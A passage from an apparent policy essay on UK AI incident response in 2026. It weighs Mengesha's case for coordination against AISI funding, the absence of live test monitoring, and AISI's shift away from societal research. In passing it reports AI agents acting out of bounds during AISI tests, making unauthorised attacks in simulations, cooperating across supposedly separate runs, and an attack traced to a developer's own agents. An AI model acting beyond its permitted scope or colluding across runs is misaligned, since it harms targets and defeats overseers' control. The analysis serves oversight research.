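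The events of 2026 support only part of Mengesha's argument. In all three incidents, the clearest delay was in noticing what the agents were doing. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and the Australian case apparently took months to notice. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm, but its agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July. It had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. A registry might have exposed that weakness, but only if somebody had thought to include the scenario.

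Mengesha accepts that monitoring is necessary but argues that coordination requires more. The dispute over access supports him. He considers a global agreement unrealistic for now, so he suggests starting with domestic schemes or bilateral arrangements, such as one between the US and the UK. Events in September showed how easily even those two countries can fail to coordinate. If the US had filed its rule of reviewing every new model first, AISI could have planned its tests around the delay.

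The UK's spending also fits his claim that response gets less money than prevention. AISI, which mainly looks for dangers before models are released, received £120 million, while the plan for containing agent incidents had no published budget of its own. But some of AISI's money may pay for that plan, and tests that reveal how agents misbehave also help people respond to incidents.

He acknowledges that, under his proposal, organisations may file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out, and officials may feel safer merely because the plans exist. The UK could test how serious these problems are by asking AISI, the NCSC, three developers and two hospitals to file plans for the same incident, then running an unannounced exercise and checking who followed theirs.

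### What happened to research on society

The money went mainly to security. The £100 million for the biosecurity laboratory equals ten years of the funding the Treasury announced in October for research on jobs and industry, and is 25 times the maximum value of the first round of systemic safety grants. Some of AISI's £120 million could still go to its societal priorities, such as over-reliance and emotional dependence. But the government presented the package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", so AISI would probably find it easier to justify another cyber test than a study of companion chatbots.

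The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also began to publish less about effects on people and society, but this change started before the incidents. From 2 February to 8 June 2026, roughly seven of the 23 posts on its blog concerned those effects, including its studies of productivity and agent tools. From then until 26 October, AISI published 18 more posts, none of which appears from its title to be on that subject. Nine of the 18 came out before AISI disclosed its incident in August, so the incident can't explain the whole change.

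One explanation is that the AI Economics Institute opened on 8 June and took over the work on employment. Blog posts are also an imperfect measure of research, because a study can take a year to appear. In September, for example, the persuasion team was still following up its earlier participants. AISI does not appear to have published how many of its staff work on each subject.

AISI spent some of its time on the incidents. Of its eight posts between the incident report and late October, one analyses why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, one describes new security for AISI's tests, and one reports that GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations. This is model safety and cybersecurity work, but the evidence that agents will cooperate across supposedly separate runs is also useful for studying systemic risk.

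Researchers can also learn about dependence on shared components from cyberattacks. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. PHP is ordinary software, but the danger was the same as with a shared AI model.

In late November, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants unable to use many online services for at least five days. Researchers could find out how many claimants phoned instead, how many payments were late, and whether staff could still do the work by hand. The department should have the call and payment records they would need, and the study would cost a tiny fraction of the October package.
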